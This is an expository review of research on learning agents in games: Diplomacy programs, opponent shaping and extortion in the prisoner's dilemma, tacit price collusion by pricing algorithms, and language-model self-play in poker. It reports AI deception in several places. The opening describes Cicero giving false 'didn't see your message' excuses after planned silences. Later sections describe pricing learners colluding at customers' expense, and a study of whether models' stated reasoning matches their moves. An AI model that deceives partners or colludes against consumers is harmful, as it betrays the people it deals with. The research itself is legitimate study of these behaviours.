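Cicero's designers tried to keep its messages consistent with its plans. According to Zijlstra's account in Dharna and colleagues, this made it go quiet when it planned to attack someone, because the filters rejected every honest message as harmful to its own interests. Afterwards it would often apologise for not seeing the other player's message in time. Zijlstra thought it had learned this excuse from human games, where people often give it after a silence. The excuse usually worked, as long as Cicero did not use it on the same player twice.

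Later programs have used larger language models. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained one to approximate a human-anchored equilibrium in the no-press game. The model chooses orders one unit at a time. In games among five programs, all playing without search, DipLLM averaged 23.0%, Cicero 20.8% and DORA 5.7%. Xu and colleagues estimate that DipLLM needed 1.5% as much training data as Cicero. Against six copies of an early imitation program, DipLLM scored 29.4%, while the same model without the Diplomacy training scored 9.9%.

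General-purpose models can also play without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models as France in the version with messages, against six copies of a small model. Larger models generally did better, but 6% to 14% of the models' orders were invalid. The small models were also too passive. One ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time, and more aggressive instructions reduced this to 24.1%.

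The two best models were OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2. Without messages, o3 was clearly ahead, but with messages the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it less likely to take their territory. These models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what the strongest models can do now.

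*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied a large Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning to play Diplomacy with messages, with no penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. Play improved in only one of the two training runs. In that run, the habits that changed over training included dividing the map into spheres of influence, writing as Napoleon, and switching languages mid-conversation. Changes in language are the kind of drift one would expect without a penalty, but the study had no comparison run with one, so the missing penalty may not be the cause.

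The opponents in all three studies were programs, which is a serious limitation because DORA also looked excellent among copies of itself. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) points out that people and language models can negotiate quite differently, so a model that does well among other models may do less well among people.

### Was DORA rational?

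One reading of DORA's results is that DORA played rationally and did poorly with people because they were irrational, making mistakes and holding grudges. DORA had learned something close to equilibrium play, and outsiders did terribly in games against six copies of it.

The two training runs of DORA are the best evidence against blaming an agent's poor results on irrational partners. Both runs used the same method, and grudges played no part in either, yet each resulting agent did badly among copies of the other. If the partners were to blame, each agent would be irrational by the other's standard, just as British and French drivers could each accuse the other of driving on the wrong side of the road.

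The alternative is that rationality among several players includes fitting in with the other players' conventions. Test 2 already implies this, since conventions are part of the policies a player has to respond to. In the tournament, Diplodocus scored about twice as much as DORA against the same pool of people, so a much better response than DORA's was available. A player can also take conventions into account without following them. The German navy broke with human practice but worked because Diplodocus could rely on how French players would react.

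If a convention is worse for everyone than some alternative, a player might sensibly accept some losses to lead the others towards the better one. This argument doesn't apply to DORA, because the scores in Diplomacy always add up to 100%, so no convention can be better than another for all seven players.

The strongest case for calling DORA rational comes under test 5, doing the best one's resources allow. It had never seen a human game, because its designers left out human data to find out what self-play could achieve alone, and the rules do not reveal which conventions people use. Starting with the wrong expectations was therefore hardly DORA's fault, but it also kept them. It computed a new equilibrium each turn on the assumption that the other players were doing the same, and in one game as Turkey it seemed to expect repeatedly that Russia would not attack.

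## Repeated dilemmas and pricing: learners that defect and learners that keep prices high

In the prisoner's dilemma, unlike in Diplomacy, all the players can gain at once by cooperating, but learners that each pursue their own reward usually fail to cooperate. In markets, however, economists worry that pricing programs might learn to cooperate with each other at their customers' expense.

### Why independent learners defect

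Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, use these payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Defect | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so in a single round the only equilibrium is for both to defect. If the game repeats indefinitely, a player can respond to a defection in the next round. The best-known strategy that does this is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

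Two tit-for-tat players each average −1 a round. A player who always defects against tit-for-tat gets 0 in the first round and −2 in every later round. With the discount factor of 0.96 that Foerster and colleagues used, this gives a discounted average of −1.92 a round, so tit-for-tat is a best response to itself and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. But it is also an equilibrium for both players to always defect, and the repeated game has infinitely many other equilibria.

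The payoffs show why learners tend towards defection. The other player's cooperation is always worth 2 to a player, and the player's own defection is always worth 1. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability *p* after the player cooperates and *q* after the player defects. Cooperating then pays only if

2γ(*p* − *q*) > 1

At γ = 0.96, cooperating gives a player a higher return only if the opponent is at least 52 percentage points more likely to cooperate after the player cooperates than after the player defects. The difference is 100 points for tit-for-tat, but close to zero for an untrained policy that cooperates about half the time whatever happened before. Policy-gradient training that starts from such policies therefore makes both players defect more.

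Foerster and colleagues call such players naive learners, because each treats the other's policy as fixed. In 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged a payoff of −1.98 a round. They nearly pass test 2 (playing a best response to the opponents they met), since defecting is the best response to constant defection. But each loses almost twice as much as it would if both cooperated.

### Shaping what the other player learns

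An opponent-shaping method takes account of how a player's behaviour affects what the other player learns. Foerster and colleagues introduced the approach to deep multi-agent learning with an algorithm called LOLA, after the initials of their paper's title. Player 1 assumes that player 2 is about to take one naive learning step, and tries to maximise its own return after that step:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁*V*₁ + δη (∇₂*V*₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂*V*₂

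*V*₁ and *V*₂ are the players' expected returns, θ₁ is player 1's weights, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are derivatives with respect to each player's weights. δ is player 1's step size, and η is the step size expected of player 2. Without the last term, the update is an ordinary policy gradient. In the last term, ∇₂*V*₁ measures how player 1's return changes with player 2's weights, and ∇₁∇₂*V*₂ measures how player 1's weights affect the direction of player 2's learning. Their product moves player 1 towards policies that lead player 2 to learn something useful to player 1.

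In the prisoner's dilemma, player 1 can encourage player 2 to cooperate by cooperating more often after player 2 cooperates than after player 2 defects. Once the difference exceeds 52 percentage points, player 2 gains by cooperating. The extreme case is tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged a payoff of −1.06 a round, and their policies matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time. When they had to estimate the derivatives from sampled games, the figures were −1.17 and 66%.

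In a separate comparison, Foerster and colleagues paired the two kinds of learner. The table shows the average payoff per round to the learner named on the left.

| Learner | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA learner |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |

A player does better using LOLA against either opponent. Foerster and colleagues also tried a second-order version, which assumes the opponent uses LOLA. It earned −1.17 against an ordinary LOLA learner, so it gained nothing from the extra step of reasoning. They left open whether an opponent that searched more widely could exploit LOLA.

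They then tested LOLA with neural networks in the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins LOLA learners took were their own colour. That share fell to about 60% when they had to infer the opponent's policy from its actions.

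However, LOLA is inconsistent when both learners use it, because each assumes that the other is naive. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" because each learner expects to shape the other without being shaped in return. LOLA also requires the opponent's payoffs and either its weights or a model of its policy, and competitors rarely share such information.

### From extortion to cooperation

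Shaping can be selfish. Suppose player 1 cooperates 60% of the time after player 2 cooperates, and never after player 2 defects. The 60-point difference is just enough to make constant cooperation player 2's best response. Player 2 then averages −1.8 a round, slightly better than the −2 from mutual defection, while player 1 averages −0.6, better than the −1 from mutual cooperation. Game theorists call this extortion. If both players try it, each can improve its own payoff by cooperating more.

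In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), agents extorted naive learners and cooperated with agents like themselves. They had to infer from play which kind they were facing. But the method needed naive learners that updated their policies on a faster timescale.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce the same result if the opponents vary enough. Their agents played 100-round games and could base each move on the whole game so far. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed policies, which had randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other under both training algorithms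 tested, one of which was a standard policy-gradient method.

Two control experiments support their explanation. Agents that trained only against other learners ended up defecting, as did agents that received information about their opponent at the start of each game. Both changes removed the agents' need to work out what kind of opponent they faced.

Weis and colleagues then reproduced the process one stage at a time. An agent trained only against the fixed policies learned to identify its opponent and switch to a best response within a single game. When they froze that agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it. When two extorting agents trained against each other, both became more cooperative. An agent that adapted to its opponent during a game was therefore vulnerable to extortion, but two such agents could also push each other towards cooperation.

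Weis and colleagues expect the result to extend to large pretrained models, which also adapt to what they have just seen, but they tested only small networks on this one game. There is some evidence that pretraining alone isn't enough to produce cooperation. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that ordinary multi-agent training pushed language models towards greedy play in every dilemma it tested.

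The proposed remedy was an opponent-shaping method from *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which avoids LOLA's second derivatives. It weights the usual policy gradient by how well the game has gone for the agent so far and by how good the current action is for the opponent. The extra term favours actions that help the opponent when the game has gone well for the agent, and actions that hurt the opponent when it has gone badly. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* also proves that LOLA does a version of this implicitly. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), language models learned to steer other learning models, sometimes exploiting them and sometimes guiding them towards outcomes that benefited both.

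Later in 2026, Lee, Wang and colleagues used training to find the learning rule itself, in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. Their system, DUOS, has one network that plays and another that updates the player's policy after each match. The second network receives only the agent's own payoffs and the moves in its own matches. It was trained to maximize the agent's total return over 100 matches, against opponents that included naive learners, copies of the agent and agents trained to exploit it.

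In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, DUOS and a naive learner both began by cooperating in about half of the rounds. After 50 matches, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. To find out why, Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with DUOS playing its final policy, unchanged, from the first match. The naive learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so it was the continuing changes in DUOS's policy that had led it to cooperate.

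DUOS cooperated with copies of itself in 93.4% of rounds overall and 99.8% by the end. Agents from different training runs also cooperated, unlike the two versions of DORA that did badly together in Diplomacy. But during training against copies, each copy's reward was the average of both payoffs, which directly encourages cooperation. Weis and colleagues provide better evidence that self-interest can lead to cooperation, because their policy-gradient agents maximised only their own returns.

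DUOS had the highest average payoff in a prisoner's dilemma tournament despite earning less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings. This is possible because a player who beats an opponent by 2.10 to 1.30 still earns less than one who cooperates for 3 points each. DUOS also had the best average across five games, but it came third of five in the Coin Game, where it learned much like an ordinary policy-gradient agent and did not shape its opponents. The form of its learning rule may have been too restrictive for that game.

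### Gathering and Wolfpack

In most real dilemmas, cooperation is a skill that takes many actions, not a single choice. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) introduced two games to study this. In Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from the game. A hit earns nothing directly, but it leaves more apples for the agent that fired. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and a capture earns more when both are close by.

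*Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), DeepMind's summary of the work, reports the effects of changing the environment and the network size.

| Game | Change in the environment | Larger networks |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Agents fired at each other more when apples were scarce | Fired more at every level of scarcity |
| Wolfpack | Lone captures became rarer as the bonus for joint captures grew | Made fewer lone captures |

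Larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues relate this to how difficult each strategy is to carry out. Cooperating in Wolfpack requires close coordination, while in Gathering an agent can cooperate just by collecting apples but has to aim its beam to be aggressive. A larger network can learn the harder behaviour more easily, whether or not that behaviour is cooperative.

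To find out which dilemma Wolfpack represented, the researchers trained some policies with a large reward for hunting together and others with a small one. They treated the two groups as cooperators and defectors, and measured how much reward each earned against the other. Depending on the settings, the payoffs matched the prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or chicken. In stag hunt, cooperating is best if the other player also cooperates, but defecting is safer. In chicken, each player wants the other to give way, but both do badly if neither does.

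Leibo and colleagues suggest treating trained agents as an approximation of the rational, self-interested person in economic theory. But agents with the same rewards behaved differently depending on the size of their networks, which affected what they could learn. This behaviour fits test 5 (doing the best one's resources allow) better than it fits perfect rationality.

### Pricing as a repeated dilemma

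Competing firms face a dilemma much like the prisoners'. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two firms that set prices at the same time in each period. Firm *i* sells

*q*_i = e^((2 − *p*_i)/μ) / [1 + e^((2 − *p*₁)/μ) + e^((2 − *p*₂)/μ)]

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the prices and μ, set at 0.25, determines how different the products are. The 1 represents the option of buying neither. Each unit costs 1 to make, so the firm's profit is (*p*_i − 1)*q*_i. In a single period, the equilibrium is for both to charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92. If these were the only two prices available, the profits would be:

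| | Other charges 1.92 | Other charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge 1.92 | 0.337, 0.337 | 0.118, 0.368 |
| Charge 1.47 | 0.368, 0.118 | 0.223, 0.223 |

Charging the low price is equivalent to defecting. Two firms can still sustain high prices in a repeated game if each expects the other to respond to a price cut. When they do this without communicating, economists call it tacit collusion. Competition law typically targets explicit agreements, so programs that learned to collude this way might not break it.

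The programs in the 2020 study used tables, not neural networks. Each could choose from 15 prices and remembered both firms' prices from the previous period, which gave 225 situations and 3,375 combinations of situation and price. For each combination, the program stored an estimate *Q* of the long-run profit. After each period it updated one entry by a rule known as Q-learning:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [profit + δ max *Q*(*s*′, ·)]

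Here *s* is the pair of previous prices, *a* is the price chosen, *s*′ is the new pair of prices, α is the learning rate and δ = 0.95 is the discount factor. The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually switched to the price with the highest estimate. A session usually ended when neither program's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods. That typically took between 400,000 and several million periods.

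Calvano and colleagues measured the result as a share of the way from competitive to monopoly profit:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The average gain was between 70% and 90%, depending on the learning rate and the amount of exploration. In the setting studied most closely it was 85%, or a profit of about 0.32 on the figures above. The gain fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

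They then stopped the learning and forced one program to cut its price for one period, to the level that would earn it the most in that period. The other program cut its own price in the next period, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices, usually within five to seven periods. For example, when both had been charging 1.78, the other program dropped its price to about 1.54. More than 95% of the forced price cuts were unprofitable overall, and they typically reduced the cutter's discounted profit by 3% to 4%.

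### Deep reinforcement learning in the same market

If a period lasts an hour, a million periods would take more than a century. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) tested whether neural networks could learn to collude faster in the same market. He used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that trains one network to estimate the value of prices and another to choose them, with a reward for keeping some randomness in the choices. With a network, one observation can also improve the estimates for similar prices, whereas in a table it changes only one entry.

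After 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly prices, the average profit gain over 100 runs was about 30%, with individual runs between 10% and 60%. Learning was much faster than with the tables, but profits were much lower. Two firms choosing prices at random from the same range would have a profit gain above 30%, so the average profit alone is not evidence of a collusive strategy.

Frick also forced one program to cut its price and found the cut unprofitable in 36% of tests. In those tests, the other program lowered its price for one period, and then both gradually raised theirs. The share of unprofitable cuts was already 41% after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, so it did not grow as prices rose. The early tests are less informative, though, because a firm gains nothing by undercutting a competitive price.

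When the price cut was profitable, the gain was usually only hundredths of a percent. However, Frick averaged the gain over 100 periods, which makes the benefit of one good period look much smaller.

PPO, the policy-gradient method that did well in small games of imperfect information, raised the profit gain above 80% in about 5,000 periods. But the programs it trained charged high prices whatever the other firm did, so a competitor could have undercut them without being punished. Both programs failed test 2, although they earned far more than they would have at the competitive equilibrium.

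*Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes the common argument that if simple programs can learn to collude, more complex ones must be even more dangerous. Frick's results only partly support this. Soft actor-critic learned to punish price cuts much sooner than the tabular learners did, but only in a minority of cases. PPO reached high prices without learning to punish at all.

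### Collusion or a failure to learn

Economists disagree about how to interpret high prices in these simulations. Calvano and colleagues argue that their programs learned a system of reward and punishment that makes high prices an equilibrium. Xavier Lambin of ESSEC Business School argues in a conference abstract that high prices result from several programs learning at once, and that the apparent punishments are spurious. He thinks mistaking them for genuine collusion has led to bad policy recommendations.

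The sceptics can cite John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes, who found that Q-learning programs could settle on high prices even when they had no memory of past prices or cared only about the current period's profit. A program without memory cannot punish a price cut, and one that ignores future profit is not deterred by later punishment. High prices in these conditions mean that the programs have failed to find a more profitable price.

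In a 2023 follow-up, *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues traced this failure to how the programs explored. Asker and colleagues had set all the initial estimates too high. Trying a price lowers its estimate, which makes the program try others until the estimates match the profits it receives. It then stops exploring, so it may never return to a low price that did badly when the other firm was also charging little. In the 2020 study, the programs explored at random instead.

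The follow-up compared the two methods in a market with identical products, where each unit cost 1 and customers would pay up to 2. Without memory, programs that explored at random nearly always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, while programs with high initial estimates settled at prices well above 1.07. The results were similar when the programs had memory but gave little weight to future profits. When they had memory and gave future profits more weight, the programs that explored at random earned more than 80% of monopoly profits and punished price cuts.

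The original study found much the same. When the programs gave less weight to the future, with δ at 0.35, the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%, and a gain of up to about 12% could come from restricting the programs to a fixed list of prices. These controls are strong evidence that random exploration does not always produce high prices by accident.

A more direct test is to compute the best response to the other program's final policy. Calvano and colleagues found that, in the setting they studied most closely, both programs played a best response along the actual path of prices in about half of the sessions. In the others, they came close, and over all sessions the programs lost an average of only 0.2% by not responding perfectly. But they rarely responded perfectly in situations that normal play did not reach, so most of the punishments were not fully rational.

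The forced price cuts are harder to interpret, because prices might return to their old level after a disturbance even if neither program is punishing the other. Calvano and colleagues reply that after a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them, which a simple return to normal would not explain. But the programs also lowered their prices in response to price increases, even though an increase by one firm benefits the other. Calvano and colleagues point out that some standard collusive strategies do this too, but agree that it is puzzling in programs that learn by trial and error.

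The evidence suggests that the 2020 programs genuinely colluded in many sessions and did something close to it in most of the rest, but it doesn't support the same conclusion about pricing programs in general. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, describes studies in which Q-learning with enough random exploration did not collude, and others in which collusion broke down when programs moved from training to a new market. It also found little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

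Frick cites a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, in which margins rose by almost a third when two nearby competitors both adopted pricing software but did not change significantly when only one did. This pattern suggests collusion, but according to the 2023 follow-up, such studies usually cannot identify why prices rose.

Naive learners, which ignore each other's learning, defect in the prisoner's dilemma, but naive pricing programs often keep prices high. The algorithm may explain part of the difference. The 2023 follow-up describes work by Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza in which Q-learning programs without memory played a prisoner's dilemma. With little random exploration, the programs could alternate between cooperation and defection indefinitely, because they updated their estimate for defection more often than the one for cooperation. With more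 exploration, they learned to defect.

### A simulated economy

Firms in a larger economy may have more ways to profit than keeping prices high. In *Simulating the economic impact of rationality through reinforcement learning and agent-based modelling*, Brusatin, Padoan and colleagues (2024) placed learning firms in a simulated economy with 1,000 workers, a bank, 20 makers of machinery and 100 makers of consumer goods. Between 1 and 20 of the consumer-goods firms used Q-learning tables to choose their prices and output. Their reward was profit, with a large penalty for going bankrupt. The others followed simple rules, such as raising a below-average price when they sold out.

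The learning firms found three strategies, depending on the market:

- Market power: when customers compared very few firms, a single learner produced little and charged very high prices.
- Dumping: when customers compared more firms, it charged slightly less than its competitors and sold much more.
- Perfect competition: when customers compared five firms and three or more learners shared the same table, they produced moderate amounts and charged about the market price.

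Learners with separate tables earned more on average than those that shared one. With four learners, some chose dumping and others chose perfect competition. With 15, a group using market power also appeared. The firms did not communicate, but they competed less directly with each other because they chose different strategies.

Replacing rule-following firms with learners always increased the economy's total output. Output became more stable only when the learners adopted perfect competition, because dumping drove more rule-following firms into bankruptcy.

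Brusatin and colleagues call the learning firms "fully rational" because the firms maximise profit. The label describes the firms' goal better than their ability to achieve it, since Brusatin and colleagues also say that the firms' policies only approximate a best response. Each firm saw just two rounded figures, the gap between its price and the market average and the gap between its output and demand.

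When three learners with separate tables all chose dumping, they earned much more than three that shared a table. Brusatin and colleagues attribute this to subtle tacit coordination, but they did not report forcing one firm to change its price to see whether the others would punish it. Without such a test, the higher profits could also come from each firm independently finding a good way to take customers from the rule-followers.

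## Language models trained by playing games against themselves

The pricing programs started from random prices and gave no explanation for settling on high ones, so economists had to infer their strategies by forcing price cuts. A language model can write out its reasoning before it moves, which should make its strategy easier to study, but that reasoning may not be what produced the move. It is also harder to tell what the model learned from the games, because it starts with a large store of human knowledge, very likely including explanations of poker and game theory.

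### One model in both seats

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play in three text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a negotiation in which two players trade goods they value differently. Their main model was Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model trained to predict text but not yet tuned to follow instructions.

Each action is a whole response, with some reasoning followed by a move in a set format. The game engine uses only the move. At the end of a game, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, or both get 0 for a draw. Training then makes the winner's responses, including the reasoning, more likely and the loser's less likely. The reward does not depend on whether a response contains reasoning or whether that reasoning is sound.

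One network plays both seats, and a prompt tells it which player it is. One seat often has an advantage. By the end of training, the first player was winning 62.4% of games, for an average reward of about 0.25 a game, compared with −0.25 for the second. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a running average of the rewards for each seat in each game and subtracted it from the reward. With averages of 0.25 and −0.25, a win counts for 0.75 from the first seat and 1.25 from the second. The subtraction leaves the average update unchanged but makes individual updates less noisy.

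Without it, training broke down within about 200 steps. The model's reasoning shrank from roughly 2,000 characters to almost nothing, so a response might contain only the word "bet", and its score on mathematics tests fell from 35% to 12%. Liu and colleagues call this "thinking collapse" and attribute it to the noise.

The collapse may depend on other details of the training. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed a similar correction from their self-play method, and the model mostly played worse but did not collapse. They penalised the model for moving away from its original behaviour, which SPIRAL did not, and they started from a model that could already reason at length.

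Another simple scheme teaches the model nothing. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, consider a model that proposes strategies for both players in a single response. If the trainer scores that response as *r* for one player and −*r* for the other, and compares all the scores as one group, the two advantages are equal and opposite, and they cancel exactly because they apply to the same words. SPIRAL avoids this because its model writes separate responses for each player.

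### What the games added

Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base on eight sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, and compared self-play with several other kinds of training.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0% |
| Poker against a fixed Mistral model | 29.6% |
| Poker against a fixed Gemini model | 33.4% |
| Imitating 25,000 winning games by a larger model | 39.7% |
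| Self-play in poker only | 43.4% |
| Self-play in all three games | 44.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems | 46.0% |
| Mathematics problems, then self-play | 47.9% |

The fixed-opponent results show that more training is not enough. Imitation produced just over half as much gain as self-play, and doubling the number of games to imitate did not help. Training on mathematics problems worked slightly better than self-play, but it needs problems with known answers.

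Much of the gain probably came from making better use of what the model already knew. The training used only about 51,000 samples, from games that contain very little mathematics. Models with more previous training also gained much less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 points, and a DeepSeek model already trained to reason gained 1.4.

The game results also suggest that ordinary instruction tuning produces most of the improvement that self-play does. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in 17.5% of tic-tac-toe games and 21.5% of poker games, fewer than a player choosing moves at random (24.5% and 31.3%). Its self-play games lasted an average of 1.69 moves, but tic-tac-toe takes at least five to finish, so it was probably losing mainly through invalid moves. After self-play, it won an average of 59.5% across six games, three of which it had not trained on. An instruction-tuned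 model without the game training won 57.6%. In Pig Dice, one of the unseen games, the base model won 0.2%, the instruction-tuned model 97.6% and the self-play model 99.8%.

Harder versions of the training games give better evidence of transfer. In poker with five cards instead of three, the self-play model's win rate fell only from 53.9% to 50.1%, while the imitation model's fell from 43.6% to 28.6%.

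In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated imitation from self-play more carefully. They had a language model write 26 new two-player zero-sum games and rejected any game whose code disagreed with a second model's independent version. Qwen3-4B-Base first learned to imitate the larger Qwen3-32B, then trained by self-play. The imitation runs in the table used the same teacher and the same amount of text, but one left out the reasoning. The scores are averages over 13 tests, so they are not comparable with SPIRAL's.

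| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Imitating moves without the reasoning | 28.8% |
| Imitating play in SPIRAL's three games | 60.6% |
| Imitating answers to problems that are not games | 60.8% |
| Imitating play in the new games | 62.5% |
| Imitating play in the new games, then self-play | 64.9% |

Imitating moves without reasoning made the model much worse. It would have helped if the model had only needed to learn the answer format, though part of the harm came from teaching the model to answer without thinking. Imitating a stronger model's reasoning on logic puzzles and mathematics problems worked almost as well as imitating it on games, so most of the 17-point gain from imitation came from copying that reasoning, whatever the subject.

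Self-play then added 2.4 points, and the gain ranged from 0.3 to 2.8 points across the four models tested. Even this small gain may not be specific to games, because Li and colleagues did not compare self-play with an equal amount of reinforcement learning on other problems.

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, which could already reason, on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi. The model's average score on seven reasoning tests rose from 60.7% to 62.8% when it worked alone, and from 72.5% to 76.0% in a system where copies of the model debate the answer. It also improved in games it had not trained on, including a larger version of Hanabi, where its score rose from 0.8 to 2.2 out of 6.

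Their comparison with fixed opponents only partly agrees with SPIRAL's. A model trained on tic-tac-toe against a fixed search program averaged 65.9% on the reasoning tests, compared with 63.5% for the self-play version. Some of these tests have only a few dozen questions, so the difference may be due to chance. However, the self-play version did clearly better at Connect Four, which neither model had trained on. A model trained on poker against a fixed opponent lost every game of tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. The case for self-play is therefore stronger for new games than for reasoning tests.

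### Whether play approaches equilibrium

SPIRAL's game results are win rates, which do not measure exploitability. Yuan and colleagues came closer to measuring it by playing 1,000 games of Kuhn poker from each seat against an exact equilibrium policy. The table gives the average number of chips won per game.

| Model | First seat | Second seat |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | −0.056 | 0.056 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.148 | −0.141 |
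| SPIRAL | −0.301 | −0.149 |
| MARSHAL, trained only on Kuhn poker | −0.107 | −0.103 |

Luck alone would typically shift each average by about 0.04, so the improvement from Qwen3-4B to MARSHAL could be chance. Even a perfect score would not show that a model had reached equilibrium, since a first player who never bluffs can also get one. The test mainly detects outright mistakes, such as calling with the jack, and all three models still made them.

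*Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) measures exploitability directly. In Kuhn poker, a Qwen model's exploitability fell from 0.705 to 0.347 after imitation, and to 0 after further training with the proposed method. A Gemma 4 model went from 0.211 to 0 through imitation alone. The method was less reliable elsewhere, as the Qwen model became more exploitable in an auction and the Gemma model became more exploitable in a negotiation.

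A model may also recognise a famous game and recall its solution. To prevent this, Nie and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B random payoff tables without names or stories. The model did well on textbook games, but with four attempts at each table it solved only 34% of the random games with two actions per player, 18% of those with three and 2% of those with five. A solution counted if its exploitability was below 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

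They then trained the model on the two- and three-action games only, rewarding it for low exploitability. Its success in five-action games rose to an average of 37%, though the three training runs ranged from 14% to 58%. Imitating a solver's answers raised it to 61%. For comparison, always choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome solves 28%.

The model had therefore learned something about computing equilibria that extended to larger games. But the reward came from a program that measured the distance from equilibrium, so this does not show that a model would learn the same thing by trying to beat itself.

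### Poker between current models

Public contests mostly use general-purpose models without special training for poker. Nine such models played Texas hold'em for five days on PokerBattle.ai in late 2025, as TechRadar reported in *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*. OpenAI's o3 won, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. Most models handled the game well but struggled with bluffing, table position and basic arithmetic.

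*LLM Poker Arena* (Ohanian, 2026) ran 15 two-player matches of 1,000 hands between six models in January 2026. GPT-5.2 did best, winning 143 big blinds per 100 hands, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. GTO Wizard AI, a specialised program that approximates equilibrium, beat Slumbot, the 2018 computer poker champion, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-5.2's much larger margin probably reflects its opponents' mistakes, and perhaps its luck, more than how close it was to perfect play.

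These rankings depend on which players enter, just as AlphaStar's rating within its league depended on the other players there. Playing against a strong fixed program is more informative. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared language models with CFR+, an improved form of counterfactual regret minimisation, and CFR+ consistently did best. The models whose reasoning they graded included GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues have since made GTO Wizard AI available as a standard opponent and tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, against it. They use a method that removes much of the luck, so they need only a tenth as many hands.

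Models can also write programs to play for them. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, by Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues, language models designed poker bots for a six-player tournament, and Claude 4 Sonnet's bots came first. None of these contests included the strongest models of late 2026, which may play much better.

### Whether the written reasoning causes the move

Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to label the reasoning in 290 poker games and 46,792 answers to mathematics problems. Late in training, the model being trained worked through separate cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the answers. This is evidence that it wrote in a similar way in both settings, but not that the reasoning produced its moves. The poker sample also focused on games the model had won.

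In one of their examples, the model held the jack and wrote that a bet might exploit the opponent's habit of calling. That reasoning is backwards, because a bluff works only if the opponent folds. The bet itself could still have been sound, since equilibrium play can include bluffing with the jack. If the model won the hand, training would reinforce both the bet and the faulty argument for it.

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, tested whether a model's action matched its stated decision and whether that decision followed from its written reasoning. The models played Texas hold'em and had to state their decision on a separate line. Their actions contradicted that decision in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

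When Wang instead used a simple program to extract the decision from the ordinary text, the apparent mismatch between reasoning and action was 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini. The program often picked an action that the model had mentioned but rejected. Lin and colleagues also reported frequent mismatches, but they used a language model as the judge, so this error may not explain their result.

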